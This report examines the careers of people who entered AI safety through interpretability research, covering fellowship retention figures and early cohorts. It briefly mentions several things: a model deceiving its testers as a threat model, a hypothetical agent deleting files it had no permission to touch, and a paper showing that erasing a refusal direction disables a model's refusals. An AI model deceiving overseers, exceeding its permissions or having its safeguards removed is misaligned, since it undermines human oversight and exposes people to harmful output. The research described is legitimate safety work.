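# What became of researchers who entered AI safety through interpretability

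## How did interpretability become a way into AI safety, and who counts as having entered through it?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a program that runs on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so the builders of a language model cannot point to the line of code that makes it answer as it does. Since about 2020, interpretability has been one of the most popular ways into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

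Much of the newcomers' interest has been in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the plain outline programmers write before the real code.

Interpretability is one of several research agendas in AI safety, each with its own problem and methods. Researchers who work on dangerous-capability evaluations, for instance, test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, mostly by setting it tasks rather than examining its internals. A threat model connects an agenda to safety by describing how an AI system could cause serious harm, specifically enough to show what would prevent it. The threat model that interpretability researchers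 cite most often is deception, in which a model behaves well while its developers are testing it but pursues something else after release. The theory of impact, meaning the chain of steps by which the research should reduce the risk, is roughly that behavioural tests cannot distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one, but examining the internals might, and a developer who finds deception can hold the model back.

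Capabilities work aims instead to make AI systems more capable. It includes pretraining (the first and largest stage of a language model's training) and product development. It requires many of the same skills as safety research, so people can move between the two without retraining.

### A project that takes weeks

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards and runs on a laptop. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out an explanation for why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John" in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and a newcomer can repeat the core of their analysis.

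The newcomer starts by writing a few hundred sentences on the same pattern with different names, and measures D, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The newcomer then makes a corrupted copy of each sentence, in which the second "John" becomes "Mary". The right answer is now "John", so D, still measured as Mary's score minus John's, turns negative.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. The newcomer runs the model on the corrupted sentence but pastes in, for one head only, the values that this head produced on the original sentence, and measures D again. The share of the behaviour that the head restores is

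(D after pasting − D corrupted) / (D original − D corrupted).

If D is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after pasting, the head restores half of the behaviour. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows that a few matter a lot and most hardly at all, and the newcomer can then look at which words the important heads attend to. In GPT-2 small, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

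Beginners are expected to do this kind of work quickly. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training course in London, covered this task and about a dozen other topics in a single week in June 2026, and set aside another week for final projects. A participant could use that second week to test whether the same heads also handle a different pattern, such as one with "he" and "she". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants who wanted to work under him in the winter of 2023-24 to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem and show their progress.

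The result is narrow, though. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught newcomers at the ML4Good bootcamps, objects in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the Mary and John analysis covers one word of output, applies only to GPT-2 small, and does not explain why those two names are the model's candidates.

### Why mathematicians, physicists and programmers took to it

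People trained in mathematics or physics find familiar material inside a neural network. The weights form matrices, much of what an attention head does is linear algebra, and a researcher can propose a hypothesis, intervene on the system and measure the effect in an afternoon. For programmers, the experiments are short pieces of code run on a public model. Both groups can start work without first settling what an advanced AI system would want or how governments should respond to it.

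A commenter under Segerie's essay wrote that interpretability has three advantages over conceptual safety research: tight feedback loops, more agreement on problems and methods, and an easier start for people from machine learning. The commenter added that researchers seldom do good work on a problem when they feel they are getting nowhere. Segerie is more critical of his own start in the field. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and took up interpretability "without asking too many questions".

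Fellowship selection also provides some evidence on this. MATS, earlier called SERI MATS, is a large AI safety research fellowship that began in the winter of 2021-22. It is a funded programme of some months that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Fellows work in streams, each following a research agenda under one or more mentors (MATS, *Winter 2026*). *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications to the programme, found that interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on oversight and control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators) favoured software engineering and soft skills. So a software background probably helps people start in interpretability more than it helps them win a place in an interpretability stream. The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects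 its own fellows and has been one of the largest.

### The crowding of 2023 and early 2024

By mid-2023, so many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability that Segerie complained about it. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in that June's ARENA course were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons at Apart Research, which runs short research events, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other subjects. All the students at the three most recent ML4Good bootcamps began with an interest in interpretability, and Segerie admits that he steered too many people towards it himself. The interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into.

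MATS's own figures from the following winter are consistent with this. Interpretability featured in 52% of the closing presentations by the 63 fellows in the 2023-24 cohort, and mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. Interpretability also filled the first day of a two-day symposium.

MATS picks its mentors before those mentors pick fellows, so the 52% reflects which researchers MATS had invited as well as what newcomers wanted. Ten of the 63 fellows worked under Nanda. A commenter on Segerie's essay suspected something similar across the whole field. A few organisations and individuals ran the best-known programmes, including the bootcamps of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, and Nanda had published a list of 200 open problems for beginners. On this view, newcomers chose interpretability more because someone had prepared exercises for them than because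 the research seemed promising.

The organiser of the 2023 ARENA course replied to Segerie in the same discussion and disputed his reading of the 14 projects, saying that they were meant to teach engineering skills and group work, and that the organisers had not at first meant to push for safety subjects. Many participants, the organiser said, chose interpretability because they had spent weeks around people doing interesting work in it, and because it offered both a taste of safety research and general training. When the course asked participants how their views on AI safety had changed, some had become keener on mechanistic interpretability and some less keen, while opinions of technical safety research as a whole rose much more uniformly. The organiser took this as evidence against the idea that interpretability was pulling researchers away from other safety work, but conceded that the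 course might have relied too much on interpretability.

That reply seems right about the projects but a little generous to the course. ARENA's three stated goals for the 2023 edition were to teach skills, to help people take career steps into alignment (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), and to help them form their own views of its different agendas. A participant whose only finished piece of safety work is on interpretability has some reason to apply for more interpretability work. Still, 14 out of 16 is a count of group exercises, so it doesn't show how many people went on to choose interpretability as a career.

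### Intake in 2025 and 2026

MATS decided after that winter that interpretability had taken up too much of its fellows' research. It planned to reduce the share from 44% that winter to 35% in the summer of 2024, with both figures counted differently from the share of presentations. Interpretability was still the largest subject in the programme and the one that most interested applicants.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable percentage for any 2025 or 2026 cohort. MATS has meanwhile become broader and much bigger. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the next summer's, which about 2,200 people applied to join. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including biosecurity, governance and founding organisations, and interpretability is one of six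 subjects within the Empirical track. Interpretability's share of the intake has probably fallen as a result, though the number of people entering through it may well have risen.

ARENA changed its timetable as well. The 2023 course taught interpretability alongside reinforcement learning and large-scale training. The course that ran in September and October 2025 had a week on evaluating language models as well as a week on interpretability, and the 2026 course kept that plan. Participants' preferences have changed less than the timetable. Of the 26 people who finished the 2026 course, nine named interpretability as their favourite part, eight named reinforcement learning and one named evaluations. One participant asked whether the course should put less weight on interpretability, given what the industry now wants. ARENA published no breakdown of the 2026 final projects by subject, so the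 earlier figure of 14 out of 16 can't be updated.

### Who counts, and as what

An interpretability entrant is someone whose first substantial AI safety project or post was in interpretability. Fellowship projects, research papers and paid posts count as substantial, but hackathon weekends and end-of-course projects done as engineering practice do not. The figures from ARENA, ML4Good and Apart Research therefore measure how many newcomers encountered interpretability early, rather than how many entered through it. The MATS figure comes closest to a count of entrants, but some of those fellows had already worked on other safety problems.

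The ARENA organiser is hard to classify under any such rule. They had done some alignment research before encountering mechanistic interpretability, but none of it made much of an impression, and they then chose interpretability over a career in finance. If the earlier work was substantial, they do not count as an interpretability entrant, even though interpretability plainly kept them in the field.

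What became of an entrant depends on the date at which one looks. Retention, for the same reason, means the share of a cohort still working in a field at a stated later date. At any such date an entrant's main work puts him or her under one of four outcomes:

- Stayed a specialist: the work still consists mainly of explaining models through their internals, whoever pays for it.
- Moved to another safety agenda: the work still aims to reduce the risks of AI, but through evaluations, control, governance or some other route.
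- Joined capabilities work: the main aim is now a more able system. A job at an AI company does not settle this, because the large developers employ safety teams too.
- Left: the person does neither safety nor capabilities work. This includes people who finished a fellowship, looked for a post and never found one, even if they would have liked to stay.

Doctoral students and unpaid independent researchers go by the subject of their research.

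These rules are harder to apply than to state. An imaginary physicist studies circuits in small models during a fellowship in 2023, joins an AI company's interpretability team in 2024, and moves in 2026 to a government institute, where he examines the internals of other companies' models. He has changed employer twice and sector once but stayed a specialist throughout.

Suppose a researcher joined a company's interpretability team in 2023 and still has the same title. She used to reverse-engineer circuits, but now she investigates why an AI agent deleted files it had no permission to touch, starting with what the agent wrote while it worked. This may be pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem and uses whatever method works, including simple ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for such work because the skills and tools of mechanistic interpretability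 researchers transfer well to important problems outside its "classic" form. She is still a specialist if she goes on to look inside the model when the transcripts don't explain enough. But if she hasn't looked inside a model in a year and spends her time designing behavioural tests, she has moved to evaluations, even though her public profile is unchanged.

A third researcher, a mathematician, spent her fellowship reading a model's intermediate layers to see how early it settles on its next word. Her company then asked her to use the same technique to make the model answer faster and more cheaply. Segerie mentions a real paper that used a very similar method for this purpose. She has joined capabilities work, because the aim is now a better product, but a list of alumni by employer would not show the change, since she has the same employer and uses much the same technique.

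## What do fellowship alumni reports show about who stayed in AI safety?

Most people who finish an AI safety fellowship appear to be in the field a year or two later, with the usual estimate at about 80%. That is probably somewhat too high, because it comes largely from alumni who answered a survey or who list their fellowship on a public profile. None of the published rates separates fellows who entered through interpretability from those in other subjects.

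### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021-22 and the summer of 2023. It received replies from 72 people, 46% of those eligible. About 35 of them (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, about 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities. The remaining 15 were doing something else.

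The usual retention figure from this survey, 78%, combines independent researchers with respondents who had a post or internship. Independent alignment researchers do count as having stayed, but fewer than half of the respondents had a post or internship in alignment or control, so 78% is far higher than the share who found a job in AI safety.

The survey also pools people who finished at very different times. Someone from the first programme had had about two years to leave the field, while someone from the summer of 2023 might have finished only months before the survey. If people tend to leave in their second year, when a first grant runs out, the pooled figure would partly hide that pattern.

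### What the missing replies could hide

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not reply. About 56 respondents were doing alignment work. Let q be the share of the 85 non-respondents who were doing alignment work too. Then

retention = (56 + 85q) / 157.

Retention could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents stayed, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow this range, even if every respondent answered accurately. The headline figure of 78% is correct only if non-respondents stayed at the same rate as respondents.

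Neither end of the range is believable. The 36% figure is right only if every alumnus who didn't answer the survey left AI safety, though some may have been too busy working at safety organisations to reply. The 90% figure is right only if all of them stayed, though 22% of those who did answer were not doing alignment work.

The replies to the MATS survey may overstate how many alumni stayed in AI safety. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to open an email from MATS, and some may find it awkward to report that the fellowship didn't lead to a career in it. The replies could also understate the number who stayed, since people looking for work may reply in the hope of help and people with demanding jobs may not bother. I expect the first effect to be larger, but that's a judgement about how people behave, and the survey doesn't test it.

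AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams for a few weeks, provides partial evidence about who stayed. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, where Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin surveyed people from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of participants. Because they expected the replies to be skewed, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not those people had answered the survey.

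In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Among the 101 people whose careers Arb looked up, 8 (8%) had plausibly changed course towards AI safety after the camp. Holton and Yagudin considered this lower rate more reliable. They also calculated that if the camp had converted none of the people who didn't answer the survey, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

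A second comparison from the same assessment is weaker. In the survey, 17 of 24 people (71%) had a job or side project in AI safety. Of the 101 people Arb looked up, 48 (just under 48%) had a publication on AI or AI safety. But many people who work in safety don't publish, and some people who publish on AI work in other areas. When Arb counted any written work on these subjects, including posts on the forum LessWrong, the share rose to 66%, close to the survey's figure.

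The evidence for an upward bias is suggestive, but it comes from small numbers at a different programme. Arb discloses in its assessment that its directors are alumni of the camp, although that would not obviously explain why the survey looked better than the career records. If MATS's non-respondents stayed at half the rate of its respondents, overall retention in 2024 was about 57%. The true figure seems more likely than not to fall between 57% and 78%, but the 57% depends on a guess about the non-respondents.

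Later career data from MATS show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, compared with about 35 to one among the 2024 respondents. A lower ratio would be expected if people in capabilities jobs had been less likely to reply in 2024, but later cohorts may have behaved differently, and the 2024 ratio is based on a single capabilities worker.

### The later figures of about 80%

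MATS has since published higher numbers in its calls for applicants. In the call for its ninth programme, it stated that 80% of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the next call, for the summer of 2026, MATS dropped the cut-off date, counted 446 fellows over four years and stated that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". MATS does not explain in either call how it found out what alumni were doing or how it treated those it could not trace.

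The cut-off date matters because many recent fellows are still on MATS funding. Of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort, 75 were continuing into a six-month extension. They were doing safety research, but no one else had yet hired or funded them. If MATS included these 75 in the later figure, they would make up 17% of the 446. The earlier statement covers fewer people, but it is the better measure of retention because it counts only those who had finished before 2025.

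The definition had also widened. The 2024 survey asked about alignment and control, while the calls refer to safety and security, which could include protecting a company's model weights from theft. The rise from 78% to 80% is too small to interpret when the definition changed between the two figures.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay, working from outside the programmes, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 67 from Pivotal. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he defined this, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the result as directional.

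Counting from profiles doesn't depend on survey responses, but Clay could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. His 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows in MATS's own total. Someone who now writes software for a bank may well be less likely to list a three-month AI safety fellowship than someone applying to safety organisations. The collection also includes people who were still in a fellowship at the time, and they count as working in AI safety almost by definition.

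About 11% of the people in Clay's collection did another fellowship after the one he was studying (7% for MATS and 15% for Pivotal). A second fellowship may be a sensible step, since some people need six months rather than three to change careers. But it means that "working in AI safety" can refer to either a permanent post or another temporary training place.

Clay cited MATS's similar percentage as support for his own. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since the two methods differ, but both probably miss a larger share of the people who left than of those who stayed, so both percentages could be too high.

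### How the other programmes compare

ARENA reports on its participants in more detail than most programmes, but it surveys them as the course ends, so its figures show their plans and job offers rather than whether they stayed in the field. At the end of its fifth course, it reported that eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, including doctoral places, and that most already had those offers when they arrived. At the end of the sixth, it counted four people with offers and 23 who were applying for full-time safety roles or planning to. At the end of the eighth, it reported that six had confirmed posts, all offered before the course.

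ARENA's end-of-course surveys show strong intentions to work in AI safety. In the sixth course, 26 of the 27 people whose answers ARENA described had an offer or planned to apply. During the eighth, average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. But many people feel this way after several weeks among enthusiastic colleagues, and the surveys cannot show how many were still in the field a year later.

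LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, reports the highest rate. In its call for winter 2027, it wrote that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". This would include someone who left a safety job after six months, so the figure doesn't necessarily measure who stayed. The programme also looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and people chosen on that basis should be more likely to do so.

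*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a comparison of the programmes' published claims, found LASR's 90% only in recruitment posts. It found the 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) for Talos, which trains people for AI policy work, only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or giving a denominator. The comparison concludes that "the strongest numbers are presented in the weakest documents." That criticism seems fair, and it also applies to MATS's 80%, which comes from calls for applicants.

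SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months, provides even less evidence about who stayed in the field. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, its research has led to full-time job offers for participants, but the page doesn't give the share of participants who received them.

The percentages in the table are based on such different definitions of staying that it would be a mistake to rank the programmes by them.

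| Source | People covered | Time since programme | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Months to over two years | Working or interning on alignment or control, or researching alignment independently | 78% |
| MATS extension follow-up | 18 of 36 fellows | About five months | Full-time AI safety work | 61% |
| MATS, call for ninth programme | Alumni who finished before 2025; response rate not given | At least several months | Working on AI safety or security | 80% |
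| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* | 647 LinkedIn profiles, nine fellowships including Pivotal | Mixed, including current fellows | Clay's own judgement | About 80% |
| Holton and Yagudin, survey | 24 people, about 10% of AI Safety Camp participants | Mixed | Job or side project in AI safety | 71% |
| Holton and Yagudin, career records | 101 people from three AI Safety Camps | Mixed | Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48% |
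| ARENA, eighth course | Participants at the end of the course | None | Confirmed full-time safety post | 6 people |
| LASR Labs | Previous cohorts; number not given | Not given | Went on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| SPAR | Not given | Not given | Full-time job offers | No rate |

Response rates matter as much as definitions. The AI Safety Camp survey received 17 positive answers from a pool of about 249 participants, so anywhere from 7% to 97% of participants could have had a job or side project in safety. The MATS survey has a narrower but still wide range of 36% to 90%.

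A high retention rate also doesn't show that a programme brought people into the field. Eight of the 24 AI Safety Camp respondents felt that the camp had nudged them towards alignment research but thought they were already heading there. This matters less for a study of what became of entrants than for a funder, because people who would have entered anyway still count as entrants. But a fellowship's retention rate partly reflects how committed people were when they applied.

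### What can be inferred about interpretability entrants

None of the rates in the table is broken down by research subject. They also count people who stayed in interpretability together with people who moved to another safety agenda, so even a 100% retention rate would not show how many entrants still did interpretability.

A cohort's overall retention rate can still set limits on the rate for interpretability entrants if they made up a large part of the cohort. In the fifth MATS programme, held in the winter of 2023-24, 52% of the closing presentations featured interpretability. If the same share of its 63 fellows worked on interpretability, about 33 did so and 30 worked on other subjects. If 80% of the whole cohort, or about 50 fellows, had stayed in AI safety, at most 30 of them could have come from the other subjects, so at least 20 of the 33 interpretability fellows (61%) would have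 stayed.

The upper limit is 100%, because all 33 interpretability fellows could have stayed along with 17 of the other 30. An overall rate of 80% is therefore compatible with them staying much more often than their colleagues, much less often, or equally often. The lower limit falls quickly if 80% is an overestimate. If 57% of the cohort (36 people) stayed, the lower limit would be 18% (6 of the 33).

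In general, if R is the retention rate for the whole cohort and p is the share who did interpretability, the lowest possible rate for interpretability entrants is

(R − (1 − p)) / p,

or zero if that comes out negative. With R at 80%, the limit falls to 43% when interpretability makes up 35% of a cohort, and it disappears altogether at 20% or below. This is a problem for newer and broader programmes. In the spring of 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, of which 18 were on mechanistic interpretability. Even if SPAR published an excellent overall retention rate, it would reveal almost nothing about the people on those 18 projects.

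The calculation for the 2023-24 cohort also has weaknesses. A presentation that featured interpretability may have had another main subject, and some of the fellows had done other safety work before. The 2024 survey covered only the first four programmes, so the rate of about 80% applied to this cohort comes from earlier fellows.

After the main programme, 50 fellows from this cohort applied for a four-month extension, and MATS accepted 36. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. The full-time rate for all 36 would be 31% if none of the other 18 were working full-time on safety, and 81% if all of them were.

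Interpretability was evidently common in this group. MATS mentions a mechanistic interpretability workshop as one of the deadlines that shaped the fellows' work, and people described interpretability software tools and Nanda's training period as helpful. If half of the 18 had worked on interpretability, at least six of those nine were still doing some safety work, since only three of the 18 were doing none. By the same reasoning, at least two of the nine, but possibly no more, were doing safety work full-time.

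The extension group should also have done better than the full cohort, because fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a research plan that reviewers rated highly to get in. Even so, about ten of the 18 were researching independently or studying for a doctorate when MATS contacted them. Most of the 18 had stayed in research, but it was too early to know whether they would find lasting posts in the field.

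MATS could answer much of the question by matching each survey reply to the fellow's stream, using records it presumably already has. The 2024 survey would still be rather small. If half of its 72 respondents had worked on interpretability, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points, so only a large gap would be detectable. Counting all 446 fellows would give a more precise answer. Clay shares his raw data on request, so someone could also match his 218 MATS profiles to the fellows' projects and record what each person works on now.

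## Where are the early interpretability cohorts now?

Most of the early interpretability researchers traced so far still specialise in interpretability. But only about one in six people in the three best-known early groups has been traced, so these careers don't show what usually happened.

One group is the 25 people who wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published in 2021. Another is the five who wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper behind the Mary and John exercise. The largest is the alumni of Neel Nanda's stream at MATS, who numbered about 50 in December 2025, according to MATS (*Neel Nanda*).

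Following named people avoids relying on who answers a survey but, like the count of LinkedIn profiles, it favours people with visible careers.

| Group | People | Interpretability specialist | Another safety agenda | In safety, agenda unclear | Capabilities work | Left | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Framework* authors, 2021 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| *In the Wild* authors, 2022 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
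| Nanda's MATS stream | About 50 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | About 40 |

"Unknown" covers everyone not yet traced to a recent account of their work, whether or not they left. Many of the 2021 and 2022 authors have public careers, so a patient search of personal sites and employers' pages would probably fill in much of that column. A zero under "Left" means only that none of the traced people had left, and they were the least likely to leave.

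Every group falls well short of having two thirds of its members placed. Percentages would therefore mislead, and the individual cases are more informative.

### The Anthropic authors of 2021

The *Framework* paper set out a way to break a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, into separate paths and work out what each contributes to the next word. The researchers applied it to very small models and found induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Nanda" the next time "Neel" appears. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda said that induction heads had turned up in basically every model anyone had examined, including one with 70 billion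 parameters.

Only a few of the 25 authors did that research. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Chris Olah and Nanda developed the theory and studied the small models. Most of the others trained models, ran the computing cluster, built software or commented on drafts. More than half of Anthropic's technical staff helped with the training infrastructure. The author list therefore partly reflects who worked at the company in its first year, and at most four of the 25 could have entered AI safety through the research in this paper.

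Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of three people who led the model training behind the paper. In a video for prospective investors, he explained how the company trains and runs its models on chips from four makers (Willison, 2026). The table counts this as capabilities work, but Brown didn't give up interpretability for it, because he was already training models in 2021.

Nanda is the only author in the table who remained an interpretability specialist. He left Anthropic before recording *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour video explaining the paper to newcomers. By 2023 he was at Google DeepMind, where he now leads the mechanistic interpretability team.

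Neel Nanda's research has changed more than his job title. A September 2026 version of MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes him as more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. He does less basic science and more work on practical problems, such as detecting deception or finding out why a model did something worrying. Sometimes he reads and edits a model's written reasoning without examining the model's internals. He still counts as an interpretability specialist because his team mainly uses models' internals to understand them and make them safer.

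Nanda less clearly entered AI safety through interpretability. He told The Inside View that he had decided to work on alignment well before he became excited about it. His interviewer recalled that he had done alignment work at several organisations before he became interested in interpretability. If any of that work was substantial, the group's most prominent interpretability researcher started in another part of AI safety.

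### The authors of *Interpretability in the Wild*

Arthur Conmy has the best-documented career of the five. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Google DeepMind in January 2025, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* still placed him there about a year later. Four years after the paper, he is still an interpretability specialist. He is offering a stream to MATS fellows for winter 2027, and in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* he asks for applicants who want to make interpretability useful and apply it to AI safety.

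Buck Shlegeris, another of the five, works on AI control at Redwood Research, which has changed direction since the paper. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* offers indirect, undated evidence of this in a former fellow's profile, which mentions working with him on control. The table counts Shlegeris as having moved to another safety agenda, but he was a leader of Redwood when the paper came out, so his move reflects a decision about what an organisation should study, which is rather different from a newcomer's choice of a first job.

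That leaves three authors untraced. With five people in the group, each of them would shift any percentage by 20 points.

### Nanda's stream at MATS

Nanda's stream is the most relevant of the three groups, because a fellowship project counts as a substantial first project and many of his fellows were new to the subject. It is also the hardest to trace, because MATS does not appear to publish a list of his fellows and the size of the group is uncertain. The September 2026 version of his MATS profile lists about 60 fellows he has worked with, while a biography further down still gives about 50 alumni.

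The closest thing to an overall record is a tally Nanda made in August 2025 while recruiting his next fellows. He had mentored about 50 junior researchers by then. Seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were leading research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. He didn't say where the other 41 or so were working.

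This list of successes comes from a call for applicants, so it doesn't show that the other 41 failed to find research posts. Neither category would include a doctoral student doing excellent interpretability research or someone at a small research organisation. The seven are best treated as a minimum, but they show that a position at a leading company was a realistic outcome for people in this stream.

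Conmy is one of the seven. He did a MATS fellowship under Nanda after *Interpretability in the Wild*, which puts him in two rows of the table, and he now works for Nanda at Google DeepMind. Wes Gurnee is very probably another. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he was in Nanda's stream in the winter of 2022-23, finished a doctorate at MIT on interpretability, and then joined Anthropic's interpretability team, where he works on extracting circuits from large language models. A survey a year after his fellowship would have recorded him as a student, which shows how long a career can take to become visible.

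The eighth specialist in the table, Robert Krzyzanowski, describes himself on the MATS site as an independent researcher focused on mechanistic interpretability and on making the training process more transparent. He almost certainly belonged to Nanda's stream, since he wrote a paper with Nanda during the winter 2023-24 programme. His profile also lists an organisation, Poseidon Research, under his name, so either that affiliation or the description may be out of date.

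The two team leaders at the UK institute work in AI safety, but their research agendas are harder to determine. One is presumably Joseph Bloom, whom Sharkey and colleagues listed at Decode Research in January 2025 and who now heads a model transparency team that works on interpretability and model monitoring. Nanda did not name the other or say what that person works on.

Research papers identify more cohort members but rarely show what they did next. Two papers from MATS's winter 2024 program, both co-authored by Nanda, credit five fellows in total. One introduced transcoders, simplified stand-ins for part of a network that make its computations easier to follow. The other used sparse autoencoders to split the output of attention heads into parts that a person may be able to interpret.

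Five more fellows co-wrote later papers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Erasing that direction stopped the model from refusing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders improve the detection of concepts inside a model when data are scarce, unbalanced, badly labelled or different from the training data. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed a sparse autoencoder that learns several nested sets of concepts at once, from coarse to fine.

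All of this is interpretability research, but it shows what the fellows did during or soon after the programme, not what they do now. The dates on MATS's list aren't a reliable guide to recent activity either, because the list puts 17 August 2026 on many papers from the winter of 2023-24, including one that already had 449 citations. Anyone who took these for recent publications would count people as active researchers because of work they finished two years earlier.

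Writing a paper with Nanda doesn't prove that someone was in his stream either. Nina Panickssery co-wrote the paper on refusal, but she did her fellowship under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which she later joined. Not everyone who studied interpretability at MATS worked under Nanda. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, published on it as a fellow under Hubinger.

### Early researchers had unusual advantages

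Nanda told The Inside View that when he took up mechanistic interpretability, the field seemed so small that he could become one of its top researchers within a year. He and his interviewer talked of about five people working on it. By 2023, he put the number at 30 to 50. Someone who joined a group of five could help choose the problems, write the introductory material and later hire the next researchers. People who arrived alongside hundreds of other applicants had much less chance to do so.

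The two papers also produced well-known results, which most newcomers don't have. The researchers' later careers partly reflect that success. A fair comparison would include people who worked on similar projects in 2021 and 2022 and found nothing worth publishing, but without a paper they are much harder to identify.

Selection is even more visible in Nanda's stream. For the programme that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. He planned to admit about 32 of them to five weeks of paid online work, ending with a two-week research project in pairs. He would then choose about eight for three months in Berkeley. The people who reached Berkeley had already shown twice that they could do this kind of research.

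It is unclear how many of the people who got no further than the online stage belong in the total of 50. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped another eight to ten write papers from their projects. Some of them did a substantial first project and so count as having entered AI safety through interpretability. If the total leaves them out, it omits entrants who just missed a place, and their later careers would probably be better evidence of an ordinary newcomer's chances.

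Many people in the stream also had relevant experience before they joined. Nanda's breakdown of his four most recent groups, as of August 2025, adds up to 33 people, including 13 postgraduates or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two former financial traders. Almost everyone had a conference paper as joint first author, although some papers were still under review. Conmy and Joshua Engels, another fellow, had each written several interpretability papers before they arrived, so the fellowship can't have brought them into the subject.

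Five of the eight fellows in the summer of 2025 had almost no experience of mechanistic interpretability. They are closer to the newcomers this report is about, but they had had little time to stay or leave. Most of the group also joined recently. If 33 of the roughly 50 people came from the four latest intakes, only about 17 started earlier.

### Do the groups differ?

The table can't show whether the groups stayed in interpretability at identical or very different rates, because the possible ranges are too wide. Nanda's stream could have anywhere from 8 to all 50 of its fellows still specializing in it. *Framework* could have 1 to 24 remaining specialists among its authors, and *Interpretability in the Wild* could have 1 to 4. The extremes are unlikely. MATS's overall figure of about 80% suggests that most of the untraced fellows are still in AI safety, though not necessarily in interpretability.

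The differences in the table come largely from how each group formed. The *Framework* group includes someone in capabilities work because the paper credited the people who trained Anthropic's models. The 2022 group includes someone who changed agenda because one of its authors was helping to run an organisation that changed direction. Nanda's stream shows neither outcome, but his tally covered only research jobs that would impress an applicant.

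Complete records would show what happened to these 80 or so people, but they would be weak evidence about other entrants. Suppose a full search found that four of the five *In the Wild* authors (80%) had stayed specialists, compared with 25 of the 50 people from Nanda's stream (50%). That difference could be due to chance. If the 29 specialists were distributed at random among the 55 people, the group of five would include at least four of them about one time in five.

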